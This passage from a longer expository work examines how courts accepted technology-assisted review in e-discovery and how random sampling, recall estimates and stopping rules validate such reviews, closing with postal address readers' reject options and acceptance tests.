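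The plaintiffs took their objections to the district judge, Andrew Carter, who upheld Peck's orders in April 2012. He could overturn them only if they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, a standard that strongly favors the first ruling. K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* quotes him as finding it "speculative" to call the method unreliable at that stage. He said he would not stop the plaintiffs from getting relevant information if the method did not work or the samples were too small. A law firm's memo, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), described the ruling as cautious and based on procedural grounds. The plaintiffs also asked Peck to step down, arguing that he was unduly partial to the technology, but he refused in June, according to White & Case. The federal appeals court in New York declined to intervene in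 April 2013, according to ComplexDiscovery's chronology.

### When the other side says no

Peck had called his decision "relatively easy" because the parties had agreed to use TAR. Within two months, a state judge in Virginia faced a harder case. A hangar had collapsed at the Dulles Jet Center, and the owners of the wrecked airplanes sued the Landow companies, which had built the hangar. The Landows wanted to use predictive coding on at least 250 gigabytes of data, but the plaintiffs refused to consent. *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* appears to have been the first case in which a court ordered predictive coding without all parties' agreement, according to Reed Smith (2012).

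The hearing was much simpler than Peck's process, with its three conferences and eleven-page protocol. Jonathan Berman, who argued against the motion, writes in Jones Day's *Predictive Coding* (2012) that Judge James Chamblin declined to hear expert testimony, ruled on the spot and signed a two-sentence order. Chamblin asked whether the software wasn't just doing the job of "a bunch of lawyers sitting in a room". The plaintiffs could return to him if they thought it hadn't worked. The Landows had promised to do better than "the 75 or 80 percent range" and to verify their results, but the order made neither promise a condition.

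Berman thought the Landows had gained little from the order, because a producing party could already use any method it believed in, and the order still left them open to later objections. His client settled before the documents were due, so he never examined them. eDiscovery Daily's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* relays later press reports that lawyers had trained the software on 5,000 of 1.3 million documents and that the review had missed about 31,000 relevant ones. The article suggests that this might be acceptable if the alternative had missed 62,000. This is the comparative standard again, but here the figure for human review is hypothetical.

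The Tax Court reached a similar result in 2014 after hearing more evidence. The IRS wanted everything on two backup tapes from Dynamo Holdings, a partnership it suspected of receiving disguised gifts. Dynamo said that checking the tapes for confidential material would cost at least $450,000 and asked to use predictive coding, which the IRS opposed as an "unproven technology". In *Dynamo Holdings Limited Partnership v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Buch (2014) heard experts from both sides. Dynamo's expert estimated that its plan would leave 200,000 to 400,000 documents to review, at a cost of $80,000 to $85,000, while the IRS's approach would leave 3.5 to 7 million, at a cost of $500,000 to $550,000.

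Buch allowed predictive coding, though he found it odd that anyone had asked permission. He said a court would not tell a party whether a paralegal, a junior attorney or a senior attorney should review paper documents, and he saw the choice between people and computers the same way. If the IRS could later support a belief that the response was incomplete, it could file another motion. This reasoning treats TAR as another way of staffing a review. The analogy slightly favors the software, because a judge has a fair idea of what a junior attorney does but very little idea of what a classification model does.

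### A right to use TAR, but no duty

In March 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* that it was "black letter law", meaning settled beyond serious argument, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He cited nine decisions by other judges, all from trial-level courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges. Some, like *Rio Tinto* itself, only recorded what the parties had agreed. Still, he could cite no judge who had rejected the technology as unreliable. In 2014, a Nevada judge had refused to let an insurer switch to TAR, but only because the insurer had already agreed to review its keyword hits by hand. She described TAR as far more accurate than either keyword searching or manual review.

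*Rio Tinto* also contains the clearest statement of equal treatment. Peck wrote that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties would then avoid it for fear that arguing about it would cost more than it saved.

Judges still disagreed about whether a producing party had to show its opponent the seed set. One federal judge in New York had required it, and another in Indiana found no authority to do so. Disclosure can catch mistakes, as in a Tennessee case between Bridgestone and IBM, where the parties reported that some seed documents coded as nonresponsive were responsive. But even a faultless seed set doesn't show what the finished review missed, and Grossman and Cormack warned that disclosing it "offers false comfort". Peck, who had praised MSL's openness in 2012, now thought the requesting party could protect itself in other ways,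 such as an estimate of recall at the end, a search for gaps in the production, and samples from the discard set.

A producing party that is free to choose TAR is also free to choose a worse method. Pauline Hyles, who was suing New York City for discrimination, asked the court to make the city use TAR instead of keywords. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and would have liked the city to use it. He still refused to order it because, under Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, the party that holds the documents is best placed to decide how to search them. He wrote that the results had to be "reasonable and proportional", not perfect or produced by the "best" tool. He added that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but "[w]e are not there yet."

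The same deference that had let a party use TAR over objections in *Dynamo Holdings* now let a party keep using keyword search, even though the judge thought it inferior. If a court will not compare methods when a party picks a new one, it has little basis for doing so when a party keeps the old one. A Delaware judge had been less deferential in 2012, when he told both sides in a dispute known as the Hooters case to use predictive coding or explain why not. He later let one side do without it because that side had too few documents for predictive coding to save much money.

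Courts abroad were moving in the same direction. In *Hyles*, Peck cites a 2015 Irish High Court decision, *Irish Bank Resolution Corp. v. Quinn*, which an appeal court upheld, and two 2016 English High Court decisions, *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* and *Brown v. BCA Trading*. A paper from the software company Relativity, which employs three of the five people who wrote the study by Ahmadia and colleagues, also lists Australia among the countries whose courts have explicitly encouraged the technology.

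### What took the place of a threshold

Courts applied two tests instead of requiring an error rate. Under the first, *reasonableness*, they considered whether the producing party had searched diligently and in good faith, using a method that made sense for its documents. In 2014, a federal judge in New York, whom Ahmadia and colleagues quote, said that one could expect only a "good faith, diligent commitment" to produce what the agreed or ordered procedure uncovered.

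*Proportionality* concerns how much searching the case justifies. When Peck ruled in *Da Silva Moore*, courts could use it to limit discovery. A 2015 amendment moved it into Rule 26(b)(1), making it part of the definition of what a party may request. Judges must weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources, which side can get the information more easily, how much the documents would help resolve the issues, and the balance between burden and benefit.

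The Dynamo figures show why these factors do not yield a fixed percentage. Raising the recall target from 75% to 80% meant 52,335 more documents. If someone had to read each one at $5, MSL's estimate in *Da Silva Moore*, that would cost about $262,000, or $360 for every additional responsive document. The expense would be absurd in a dispute over $300,000 but trivial in one over $300 million. A fixed target would ignore that difference, requiring the expense in both disputes if set at 80% and in neither if set at 75%, even if the 726 additional responsive documents were likely to include the most important ones. The same increase in recall might cost very little with a better model or a collection that had a higher proportion of responsive documents.

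That argument is strong against one threshold for every case, but weaker against setting a number for a particular case once the lawyers have trained the software and can see what each level of recall would cost. Peck himself expected the stopping point to depend on "what the statistics show for the results." But few judges have said what would be enough. Ahmadia and colleagues observe that federal courts have not addressed successful discovery often enough, or in general enough terms, to give litigants a standard.

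### The poor review that passed

Critics argue that a producing party can take all the expected steps, miss a great deal and never learn of it. The judge approves the method before there are any results, on the understanding that the requesting party may object later. But under another Sedona principle that Peck cites in *Hyles*, the requesting party must then show that the search was inadequate, and the best evidence of that is in the discard set, which it cannot read.

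The critics' best example is what happened next in *Dynamo Holdings*. The IRS coded 1,000 random documents to train the software and another 1,000 to test it. When the model did badly, the IRS coded 1,200 more. It then picked the 95% recall target and received about 174,000 documents, 43% of the collection. Dynamo had predicted that 12,705 would be responsive, but the IRS found only 5,796. *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* calls the results "exceptionally poor" and suggests that the training was at fault. Only 1.4% to 3.1% of the collection was responsive, so the first 1,000 training documents would have included just 14 to 31 responsive examples. The reviewers may also have coded inconsistently, or defined responsiveness more loosely in training than at the end. True recall was probably well below 95%, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

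In 2016 the IRS asked the court to make Dynamo produce more documents containing certain search terms. Buch denied the motion in an order that K&L Gates' *Use of Predictive Coding was “Reasonable Inquiry”* (2016) describes. He was willing to assume that the response was flawed because recall was too low. But he said the request rested on two myths: that human review is the gold standard, and that a response to discovery must be perfect. The rules require only a "reasonable inquiry", and Dynamo had made one by using predictive coding as the parties had arranged.

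This goes much further than the 2014 ruling, in which Buch had told the IRS to return if it could support a belief that the response was incomplete. When the IRS did return, even an assumed shortfall in recall was not enough. The two myths do not justify the outcome by themselves. A court should tolerate some misses because no review is perfect, but that does not explain why it should tolerate this many, and nobody had established how many there were. If a party only has to follow the agreed steps, a review with 40% recall can pass as easily as one with 90%.

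The IRS had an unusually large role in the review it complained about, since it coded the training documents and chose the recall target. It also declined an offer to check a further 1,000 documents as a validation sample, though Dynamo had said the sample was unlikely to improve the model. A required error rate might not have helped much either, because the review had a recall target of 95%, higher than most courts would set, and Dynamo nominally met it by lowering the cut-off until nearly half the collection scored above it.

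Defenders of TAR can also point out that lawyers reviewing by hand had always set aside documents that their opponents never saw, and courts had not asked them for a recall figure. Holding both methods to the same standard, as Peck argued, is fair to the producing party, but it gives the requesting party no assurance, because both methods could be equally bad if nobody has measured them.

Much therefore depends on whether the process includes a check that the other side can inspect. MSL promised one in *Da Silva Moore*, and the plaintiffs could have taken the results back to court. Judge Chamblin's two-sentence order in Virginia did not require one, and the text of Rule 26(g) does not either. Some later judges made the parties validate their reviews and disclose the results. In a 2018 antitrust case against several airlines, which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, the validation results exposed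 significant deficiencies in one party's production.

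## What a random sample can prove about a finished review

Lawyers usually check a finished review by reading a random sample of documents from the discard set. Any responsive documents in the sample are ones the review missed, and their share of the sample is an estimate of elusion. The check costs far less than the review, and the other side can inspect the result. But the estimate has a margin of error, which is often too wide to settle the parties' dispute.

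### From elusion to recall

To get from elusion to recall we need the size of the discard set, which the software reports exactly, and the number of responsive documents that the review found:

1. documents missed = elusion × size of the discard set
2. recall = documents found / (documents found + documents missed)

In the million-document example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an elusion of 5% meant a recall of only 55%. The review discarded 900,000 documents, of which 5%, or 45,000, were relevant. It found 55,000 relevant documents, so recall was 55,000 / (55,000 + 45,000).

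An excellent review can have the same elusion. If half of the million documents were in the discard set and the review had found 450,000 responsive ones in the other half, an elusion of 5% would mean 25,000 missed documents and a recall of 95%. A limit on elusion alone, such as the 3% limit in the generative AI case *James v. Cerebras*, therefore does not determine recall. Ahmadia and colleagues note that an elusion of 3% can correspond to a recall of 55%, 75% or 95%.

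Some teams calculate recall without sampling the discard set. They estimate the total number of responsive documents from a random sample at the start, then divide the number found by that estimate. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this method "seriously flawed". If the first sample happens to contain too few responsive documents, the calculated recall can exceed 100%. If it contains too many, a team waiting to reach the estimated total may read the whole collection without getting there.

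### How many documents to read

In the earlier lawsuit with a million emails, the software found 40,000 responsive ones and left 10,000 among the 920,000 it discarded. The lawyers don't know it missed 10,000. If they read a random sample of 2,399 discarded emails, the sample size in *Da Silva Moore*, and find 26 responsive ones, they would estimate elusion at about 1.1% and recall at 80%.

Another random draw would have contained a few more or a few fewer missed emails. A 95% confidence interval allows for this because it comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. Here the interval puts elusion between 0.7% and 1.6%, or 6,500 to 14,600 missed emails.

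The table compares this case with one in which only 5,000 of the million emails are responsive and the software finds 4,000 of them. Both columns treat the number found as exact.

| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responsive emails found | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Size of the discard set | 920,000 | 954,000 |
| Responsive emails in a sample of 2,399 | 26 | 3 |
| Estimated recall | 80% | 77% |
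| 95% confidence interval for recall | 73% to 86% | 53% to 94% |

The lawyers read the same amount in both cases, but in the second they can't tell a poor review from an excellent one because three responsive documents are too few to support a firm estimate. When responsive documents are this scarce, a sample of the same size will rarely contain many more than three.

Lawyers often plan their samples with a formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence, where *p* is the share being estimated and *n* is the sample size:

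margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, where 385 documents give a margin of five percentage points and about 2,400 give two. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), Yang, Lewis and Frieder describe an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 among e-discovery lawyers. It led to a rule for ending a review after 2,399 documents plus another 1.2 for every responsive document found.

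Recall is a share of the responsive documents, so a margin of five points requires a sample with 385 responsive documents rather than 385 documents in total, as Ahmadia and colleagues point out. If 25% of all the documents are responsive, a random sample of 1,600 is enough. If only 1% are, Yang and colleagues calculate that the lawyers would have to read about 38,500. At the $5 a document that MSL estimated in *Da Silva Moore*, this would cost about $192,500, nearly as much as MSL proposed to spend on reviewing and producing its emails.

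The obvious alternative is to accept a wider interval. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. The review selects 8,500, and a sample of 1,500 from the rest contains 10 responsive documents. They estimate recall at 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because they treat the total of 10,000 as known, although it was estimated from an earlier sample. Counting the responsive documents the review found would help. If reviewers had read all 8,500 selected documents and confirmed that 6,700 were responsive, the same sample would give a recall interval from 53% to 80%.

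Sometimes the sample contains no responsive documents. If elusion were 1%, the chance of drawing 299 documents with no responsive ones would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. A clean sample of 299 therefore rules out an elusion above 1% at 95% confidence. For other limits at the same confidence, the required sample size is approximately three divided by the limit, which statisticians call the rule of three.

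A clean sample can prove less than it seems to. In the first column of the table, an elusion of 1% would mean 9,200 missed emails, so a clean sample of 299 guarantees a recall of at least 81%. In the second column, 1% of the discard set is 9,540 emails, more than twice as many as the software found, so the same clean sample guarantees only that recall is at least 30%.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

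Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered a more thorough check. The plaintiffs accused chicken producers of colluding to limit supply, according to the eDiscovery Daily Blog. Gilbert had appointed Maura Grossman, co-author of the 2011 study of TAR and manual review, as special master, an outside specialist who helps a court manage a case. Both signed the order, which set out these steps for a party that had used TAR:

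1. Once the party believes it has identified substantially all the responsive documents, it divides the collection into three groups: those the review identified as responsive, those a person coded as nonresponsive, and those TAR excluded without anyone reading them.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of their group or earlier coding. A subject matter expert, who should be an attorney familiar with the case and the requests, then codes them all. This person may have worked on the original review.
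4. The party gives its opponent and the special master an estimate of recall and a table with the group and new coding of every sampled document. It also hands over each responsive document in the sample that it had not already produced or marked for production, unless the document is privileged.
5. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the second and third groups still hold a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the party repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles disagreements, and either side can then go to the court.

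Here is how the estimate works, with invented figures:

| Group | Size | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identified as responsive | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Coded nonresponsive by a person | 50,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Excluded by TAR, unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

Recall is 45,000 / (45,000 + 2,500 + 9,000), or about 80%. A simple elusion test of the unread documents would have counted 50,000 documents as found and 9,000 as missed, for a recall of 85%. The protocol gives a lower figure because it also counts mistakes by the people who read the documents the software selected. The order does not require a confidence interval, which would be roughly 74% to 85% in this example.

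The same validation applies to a party that reviews everything by hand. Such a party has no third group, so it samples 2,500 documents from the second. Peck had argued in *Rio Tinto* that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than manual review. In practice, that equal treatment often meant testing neither method, whereas Gilbert required tests of both.

The blind coding in the third step matters because an expert who knows a colleague has rejected a document may be inclined to agree. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass, in which the expert sees the earlier decisions, reconsiders any conflicts and logs every change. This could correct real mistakes, but it also gives a lawyer who works for the producing party a chance to explain misses away.

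Even without a second pass, the opponent has to trust the expert's judgment. The opponent receives the missed documents that the expert considers responsive, but not those the expert considers nonresponsive. An expert who reads the requests narrowly will find fewer misses and report a higher recall, and the table of coding decisions won't show that the reading was narrow. The protocol also depends on the collection being complete. If the party used keywords to shrink the collection before the review, no sample will contain the documents that the keywords excluded.

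### What the parties fought over

Other courts dealt with parts of the same problem. In September 2015, six months after Peck's opinion in *Rio Tinto*, the court in that case set up a validation protocol for judging whether each side's production was adequate. Ahmadia and colleagues list this and several later disputes, over which the argument moved from whether to validate at all to the details of the test.

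In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the parties disagreed about who had to look for missing documents. One proposal required the defendant to run an elusion test at the end of its review, and the other left it to the plaintiff to point out what seemed to be missing. The court saw value in the elusion test. That makes sense, because a plaintiff can notice a missing attachment or a month without emails, but not a missing document that nothing else refers to. By the time of *In re Diisocyanates* (2021), the dispute was about how to run an elusion test, and the court had to weigh two competing methods.

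Sample size was one of the issues in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024). According to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two points, while OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of about 3,400 documents, and OpenAI's requires 385. If a sample of 385 from our discard set of 920,000 emails contained four responsive emails, recall could be anywhere from 62% to 94%.

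The parties in *Tremblay* also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman told each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review, explain how it had done so and disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of all responsive documents in the collection that its whole method identified. He did not impose either side's figures.

An end-to-end test can produce a much lower recall figure than a test of the TAR stage alone. Suppose keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents, and TAR then finds 80% of those. A test of the TAR stage will show 80% recall, but the party has found only 56% of the responsive documents it started with. A party that chooses the test's scope can therefore make a weak search look good, even with an honest sample. In *In re Insulin Pricing* (2025), both sides accepted that the TAR model needed validation but disputed which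 documents the test should cover.

In the 2024 Uber litigation, the company had agreed to disclose recall and prevalence, but the parties disputed whether it also had to disclose the quantities used to calculate them. Those quantities are needed to judge how precise the recall estimate is. A recall of 80% might mean that the review had found 8 of the 10 responsive documents in a sample, or 320 of 400. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% in the first case and 76% to 84% in the second.

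An opponent can also use the underlying counts to check the arithmetic. Validation figures can expose a poor review, as they did in the antitrust case *In re Domestic Airline Travel* (2018).

A random sample is good for estimating how many documents a review missed, but poor for finding a small group that matters. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), someone ran an additional search term against the discard set, and the results cast doubt on the elusion test. The search results and the test can both be accurate. Suppose 100 of the 920,000 discarded emails use a code name for a secret agreement. A random sample of 2,399 has a 77% chance of containing none of them, while a search for the code name will find them all. Another Illinois court, in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), used a validation worksheet to estimate both the number and the importance of the missed documents, and to suggest what had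 gone wrong.

### The 75% to 80% target

Many lawyers consider a review complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%, a threshold that looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation. The defense lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study asked for 75%, and the Landow companies promised "the 75 or 80 percent range" in 2012. Two of Cormack and Grossman's rules for ending a review have a target of 70%, according to Yang and colleagues. The *Broiler Chicken* order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as "consistent with" an adequate review.

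That order gives the best clue to why a target in this range might be sensible, because it applies the range to reviews scored by an expert who hasn't seen the earlier coding. As we saw, even two competent lawyers may have a recall of only about 65% when one is measured against the other. A review that reaches 70% to 80% against an independent expert is therefore doing about as well as a second lawyer could. This argument doesn't support the same target when the person who trained the software also scores the result, because much of the disagreement then disappears and 80% is easier to reach.

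Gilbert did not treat the range as a pass mark. Depending on what it had missed, a review somewhat below the range could be adequate, and one above it could be inadequate. Missing ten copies of an email already in the production does little harm, but missing one new email that proves the plaintiffs' case may justify more searching.

Ahmadia and colleagues also reject a fixed threshold, partly because cases have different needs and partly because the recall figure is only an estimate. They advise parties to discuss criteria before the review but to be wary of committing to a number, and to leave room to renegotiate if reaching it proves too expensive. This is realistic, because nobody knows in advance how hard a collection will be to review. It also suits the producing party, which can wait for its result before arguing about what counts as enough.

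Ahmadia and colleagues cite an earlier exchange among lawyers and researchers about the role of recall. Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks (2013) discussed using recall and other validation statistics to satisfy Rule 26(g), under which a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. They described the duty as a diligent, good-faith search, limited by proportionality, that need not be perfect. Grossman and Cormack (2014) replied in the same journal and questioned how useful recall was for judging whether discovery had succeeded.

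Both positions have merit. A recall estimate would have exposed the lawyers' error in the 1985 study. But an estimate with an interval from 53% to 94% is weak evidence, and it treats every responsive document as equally important. The protocol that Grossman signed four years later looks like a compromise. It requires a recall estimate but does not treat it as decisive, and it makes the party hand over the missed documents found in the sample so that its opponent can judge their importance.

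If a court wants to set a recall target, it should at least specify who codes the sample, which documents the sample covers, and whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach the target. Otherwise, "80% recall" could describe very different reviews.

### Sampling until the target is met

A team using TAR 2.0 has to decide when to stop reading. One common method is to draw a random sample before the review, have people code it, and withhold that coding from the software. After each batch, the team checks what share of the sample's responsive documents the review has found, and stops the first time that share reaches the target, say 80%.

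Lewis and colleagues show that this biases the result. The estimate wobbles around the true recall, and a team that stops as soon as the estimate crosses the line is more likely to stop when it is too high. Their proof uses an artificially simple collection of *N* documents, all of them relevant, with a recall target of 50%. The team draws *n* documents in advance and stops when it has come across half of them. On average, recall at that point is

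½ × *n*/(*n* + 1) × (*N* + 1)/*N*

which is below 50% whenever the sample is smaller than the collection. With a sample of 10 from a very large collection, it is about 45%. With 100, it is 49.5%.

A larger sample nearly removes this average shortfall, but any single review can still fall well short. Yang and colleagues point out a team that stops when its estimate equals the target will fall short of the target about half the time, if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Such an estimate is a poor basis for telling a court that the review found 80% of the responsive documents.

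Repeated elusion tests have a similar problem, because each attempt gives the review another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a team stops when a random sample of 299 discarded documents contains no responsive ones, and otherwise reads a little more and draws a new sample. If elusion is really 1%, the review has a 5% chance of passing a single test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, assuming the extra reading barely changes elusion. Under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, the party also repeats the validation when the first result is unsatisfactory, without any adjustment for the extra attempts.

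Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this bias, which they call the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound:

1. Before the review, draw a random sample, have people code it and count the responsive documents in it. Call this number *r*.
2. Choose a recall target *t* and a confidence level, such as 80% and 95%.
3. Calculate how many of the *r* documents the review must find before it may stop. This is the smallest whole number *j* for which a binomial variable with *r* trials and success probability *t* has at least a 95% chance of being below *j*.
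4. Run the review in any order, and stop when it reaches the *j*th responsive document from the sample.

With 50 responsive documents in the sample, the team must find 45 of them. If recall were still below 80%, the chance of finding that many would be less than 5%. The team can check its progress as often as it likes, because it set the stopping point before the review started and a lucky estimate can't change it.

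| Responsive documents in the sample | To find under the common method | To find under the new rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 12 | 14 |
| 30 | 24 | 28 |
| 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 158 | 127 | 135 |
| 457 | 366 | 380 |

A small sample takes little work to code but can make the review much longer. If the sample contains only 14 responsive documents, the team must find every one, and it may have to read most of the collection to reach the last. Lewis and colleagues tested this on news stories, using nine subject categories and 100 random samples of each size. In one category, the worst case with a sample of 14 took fourteen times as much work as the worst case with a sample of 30. In one difficult category, the longest review with a sample of 14 stopped only after 759 of 805 batches.

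The researchers regard overshooting the target as waste because the producing party pays for the extra documents, even though the requesting party would be glad to have them. Coding a larger sample usually saved more reading than it added, though the best sample size depended on how rare the responsive documents were and how hard they were to find.

When only 1% of documents are responsive, a team has to code about 5,000 random documents to find 50 responsive ones. Many reviews instead use a rule of thumb, such as stopping when recent batches contain few responsive documents. If only one document in 50 in those batches is responsive, the team will have to read about 50 more to find the next one. This gives a fair idea of how much work further review would take, which is useful in an argument about proportionality, but it doesn't show what share of the responsive documents the team has found.

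### The least a sample must contain

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that some of these expenses are unavoidable, at least for a test that must work whatever the documents contain.

Checking the selected documents, however many are checked, cannot establish an upper limit on how many relevant documents the review missed. Two collections could have identical selected documents even if every discarded document is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. A person who reads only the selected documents would see the same thing in both cases and have to reach the same conclusion. The requesting party is in this position when it has only the production.

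Suppose a party wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its review missed fewer than *m* documents, and wants the test to succeed at least half the time when the review missed none. It must then read, on average, at least 0.45*N*/*m* discarded documents, where *N* is the total number discarded. This holds even if the party chooses each document based on what it has already read.

By this formula, ruling out 1,000 or more misses among the 954,000 discarded emails in our second review requires reading at least 429 documents. A simple random sample would need about 2,860 documents, none of them responsive. A better design might save some reading, but halving the number of misses to rule out would still double the minimum.

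Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a lower limit for recall that allows for uncertainty about both how many relevant sentences the software missed and how many it found. In their example, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. People check 300 of the 70,000 discarded sentences and find none that are relevant, then check 500 of the selected ones and find 100 that are. The estimated recall is 100%, because the sample of discarded sentences contains no misses. But the lower limit is 85.3%, because the samples show with at least 95% confidence only that the software missed no more than 853 relevant sentences and found at least 4,983.

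If one of the 300 discarded sentences had been relevant, the limit on misses would have risen to 1,287 and guaranteed recall would have dropped to about 79%. Two would have lowered it to about 75%. A party that had promised to show recall of at least 80% could therefore pass or fail because of a single sentence.

If a review fails the test, the party will usually study the missed documents and improve the software. It can't then use the same sample to show that the improved version works, because it has adjusted the software to those documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample or a method for repeated testing chosen in advance. A fresh sample keeps each test valid but still gives the party another chance to pass by luck. One simple remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. A party that wants up to five attempts at ruling out an elusion of 1%, with a combined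 5% chance of a false pass, can allow a 1% chance of a false pass on each. To pass, it then needs a sample of 459 documents with no relevant ones, instead of 299.

These guarantees assume that the people who code the sample make no mistakes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct the limit on misses for coder error by dividing it by the lowest share of relevant items that the coders could be expected to recognize. If the coders catch at least 80%, the limit of about 850 missed sentences rises to roughly 1,070. To use this correction, a party must know its own expert's minimum recall, which lawyers seldom measure.

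## Letting the machine decline to decide

TAR software puts every document on one side of the cut-off or the other, even when the score is so close to it that the choice is little better than a guess. An address reader can instead leave an envelope to a person when it can't read the address with enough confidence. Engineers call a rule for doing this a *reject option*. It let the Postal Service (USPS) start with machines that failed on a large share of the mail, because people could still sort the unread letters the old way.

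### When to hand an envelope to a person

A reject option needs a threshold, a level of confidence below which the machine gives up. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on character recognition, showed in 1957 how to choose it. The machine should accept its best reading only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of handing the envelope over:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a misreading < cost of handing it over

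Here *p* is the probability that the reading is correct.

Planning papers from 1994, filed with USPS's *Request for Additional Funding for Remote Computer Reading* (1991), assume that a clerk types in 587 addresses per hour of work at $18.67 an hour, so handing an address to a clerk costs about three cents. If a misreading costs 60 cents (an invented figure), the machine should accept a reading when its chance of being wrong is below 5%, because the expected cost of an error is then less than three cents.

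The table applies this to an invented batch of 1,000 letters. The machine's confidence takes only five values, and each one matches how often the machine is right. For example, 92% of the readings made with 92% confidence are correct.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Letters read | Misread | Error rate | Left to clerks | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.8% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 500 | $15.60 |
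| 98% | 700 | 5 | 0.7% | 300 | $12.00 |
| 92% | 800 | 13 | 1.6% | 200 | $13.80 |
| 80% | 900 | 33 | 3.7% | 100 | $22.80 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 93 | 9.3% | 0 | $55.80 |

Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the share of mail the machine reads. The cheapest threshold is 98%, as Chow's rule predicts. Lowering it to 92% would add 100 letters, each with an 8% chance of error. The eight expected misreadings would cost $4.80, while clerks could type in all 100 addresses for $3. Raising the threshold to 99.8% would prevent four misreadings but cost more than it saved. If a misreading cost only 30 cents, the machine could accept a 10% chance of error, so it would be worth accepting the 92% readings.

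Clerks also make mistakes. If they get 2% of addresses wrong, an envelope handed to them still has a 2% chance of the same 60-cent loss, so the machine may accept readings with up to a 7% chance of error. The rule therefore compares the machine with human reviewers on each envelope.

### The first readers and their acceptance tests

The Postal Service's governors approved the purchase of automated equipment in late 1980. The first reader went into service in Los Angeles in 1982, according to the trade magazine *Mailing Systems Technology*. Burroughs and Pitney Bowes each contracted to supply 126 machines. *Review of Postal Automation Strategy* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the two companies built Japanese and Italian designs under license because no American manufacturer had a reader that met the specifications.

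*Conversion To Automated Mail Processing And Nine-Digit ZIP Code* (1983), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined how mail-processing machines were tested. Under the original contracts, each machine had to pass 16 subtests in a week. GAO's statisticians found that a machine that met the requirements might never pass all 16 in one attempt. For example, if a good machine has a 90% chance of passing each subtest and the results are independent, it has only a 19% chance of passing them all. But letting a machine repeat only the subtests it had failed might be too lenient, since even a poor machine would eventually pass.

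Both companies' machines repeatedly failed their tests. In early 1983 the Service and the contractors agreed on a new criterion, the cost of processing 1,000 letters, which combined the machine's speed, read rate and error rate. Pitney Bowes then passed eight tests in a row. GAO considered the new plan fair, although changing a test because machines keep failing it looks bad. The change made sense because a cost figure, like Chow's rule, allows a higher read rate to offset some extra errors, or fewer errors to offset a lower read rate.

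GAO was more critical of how the Service tested its barcode sorters:

- The acceptance test took about one day, too short to reveal design defects.
- In the two tests that GAO watched, the contractor's own employees fed the machine and cleared jams.
- At least five people staffed the test. In normal operation GAO saw only one person emptying each sorter's bins, often too busy to prevent jams. One of the machines would have failed if it had jammed any more.

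In daily use, the sorters processed letters at 68% of the target speed. The Service promised to run longer tests, with its own employees at normal staffing levels.

It had already begun longer tests of the address readers on GAO's advice. One machine from each company ran for eight weeks and performed below target. The Service blamed start-up problems. It retrained its staff, the contractors fixed known faults and tuned the machines, and a two-week retest followed in August 1983. For this retest the Service also removed some kinds of mail that it had left in before, more of it at the Burroughs site. The Office of Technology Assessment published the results:

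| | Share read | Required | Error rate | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Burroughs, metered business mail | 80% | 62.1% | 1.5% | 2.37% |
| Burroughs, mail from other post offices | 60% | 53.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Pitney Bowes, metered business mail | 72% | 67.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Pitney Bowes, mail from other post offices | 62% | 57.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The Office concluded, partly from these figures, that the readers now essentially met their specifications. GAO, which knew how the Service had prepared the retest, considered this the best performance attainable at the time, so the results are a poor guide to how the readers performed in a sorting plant on an ordinary night.

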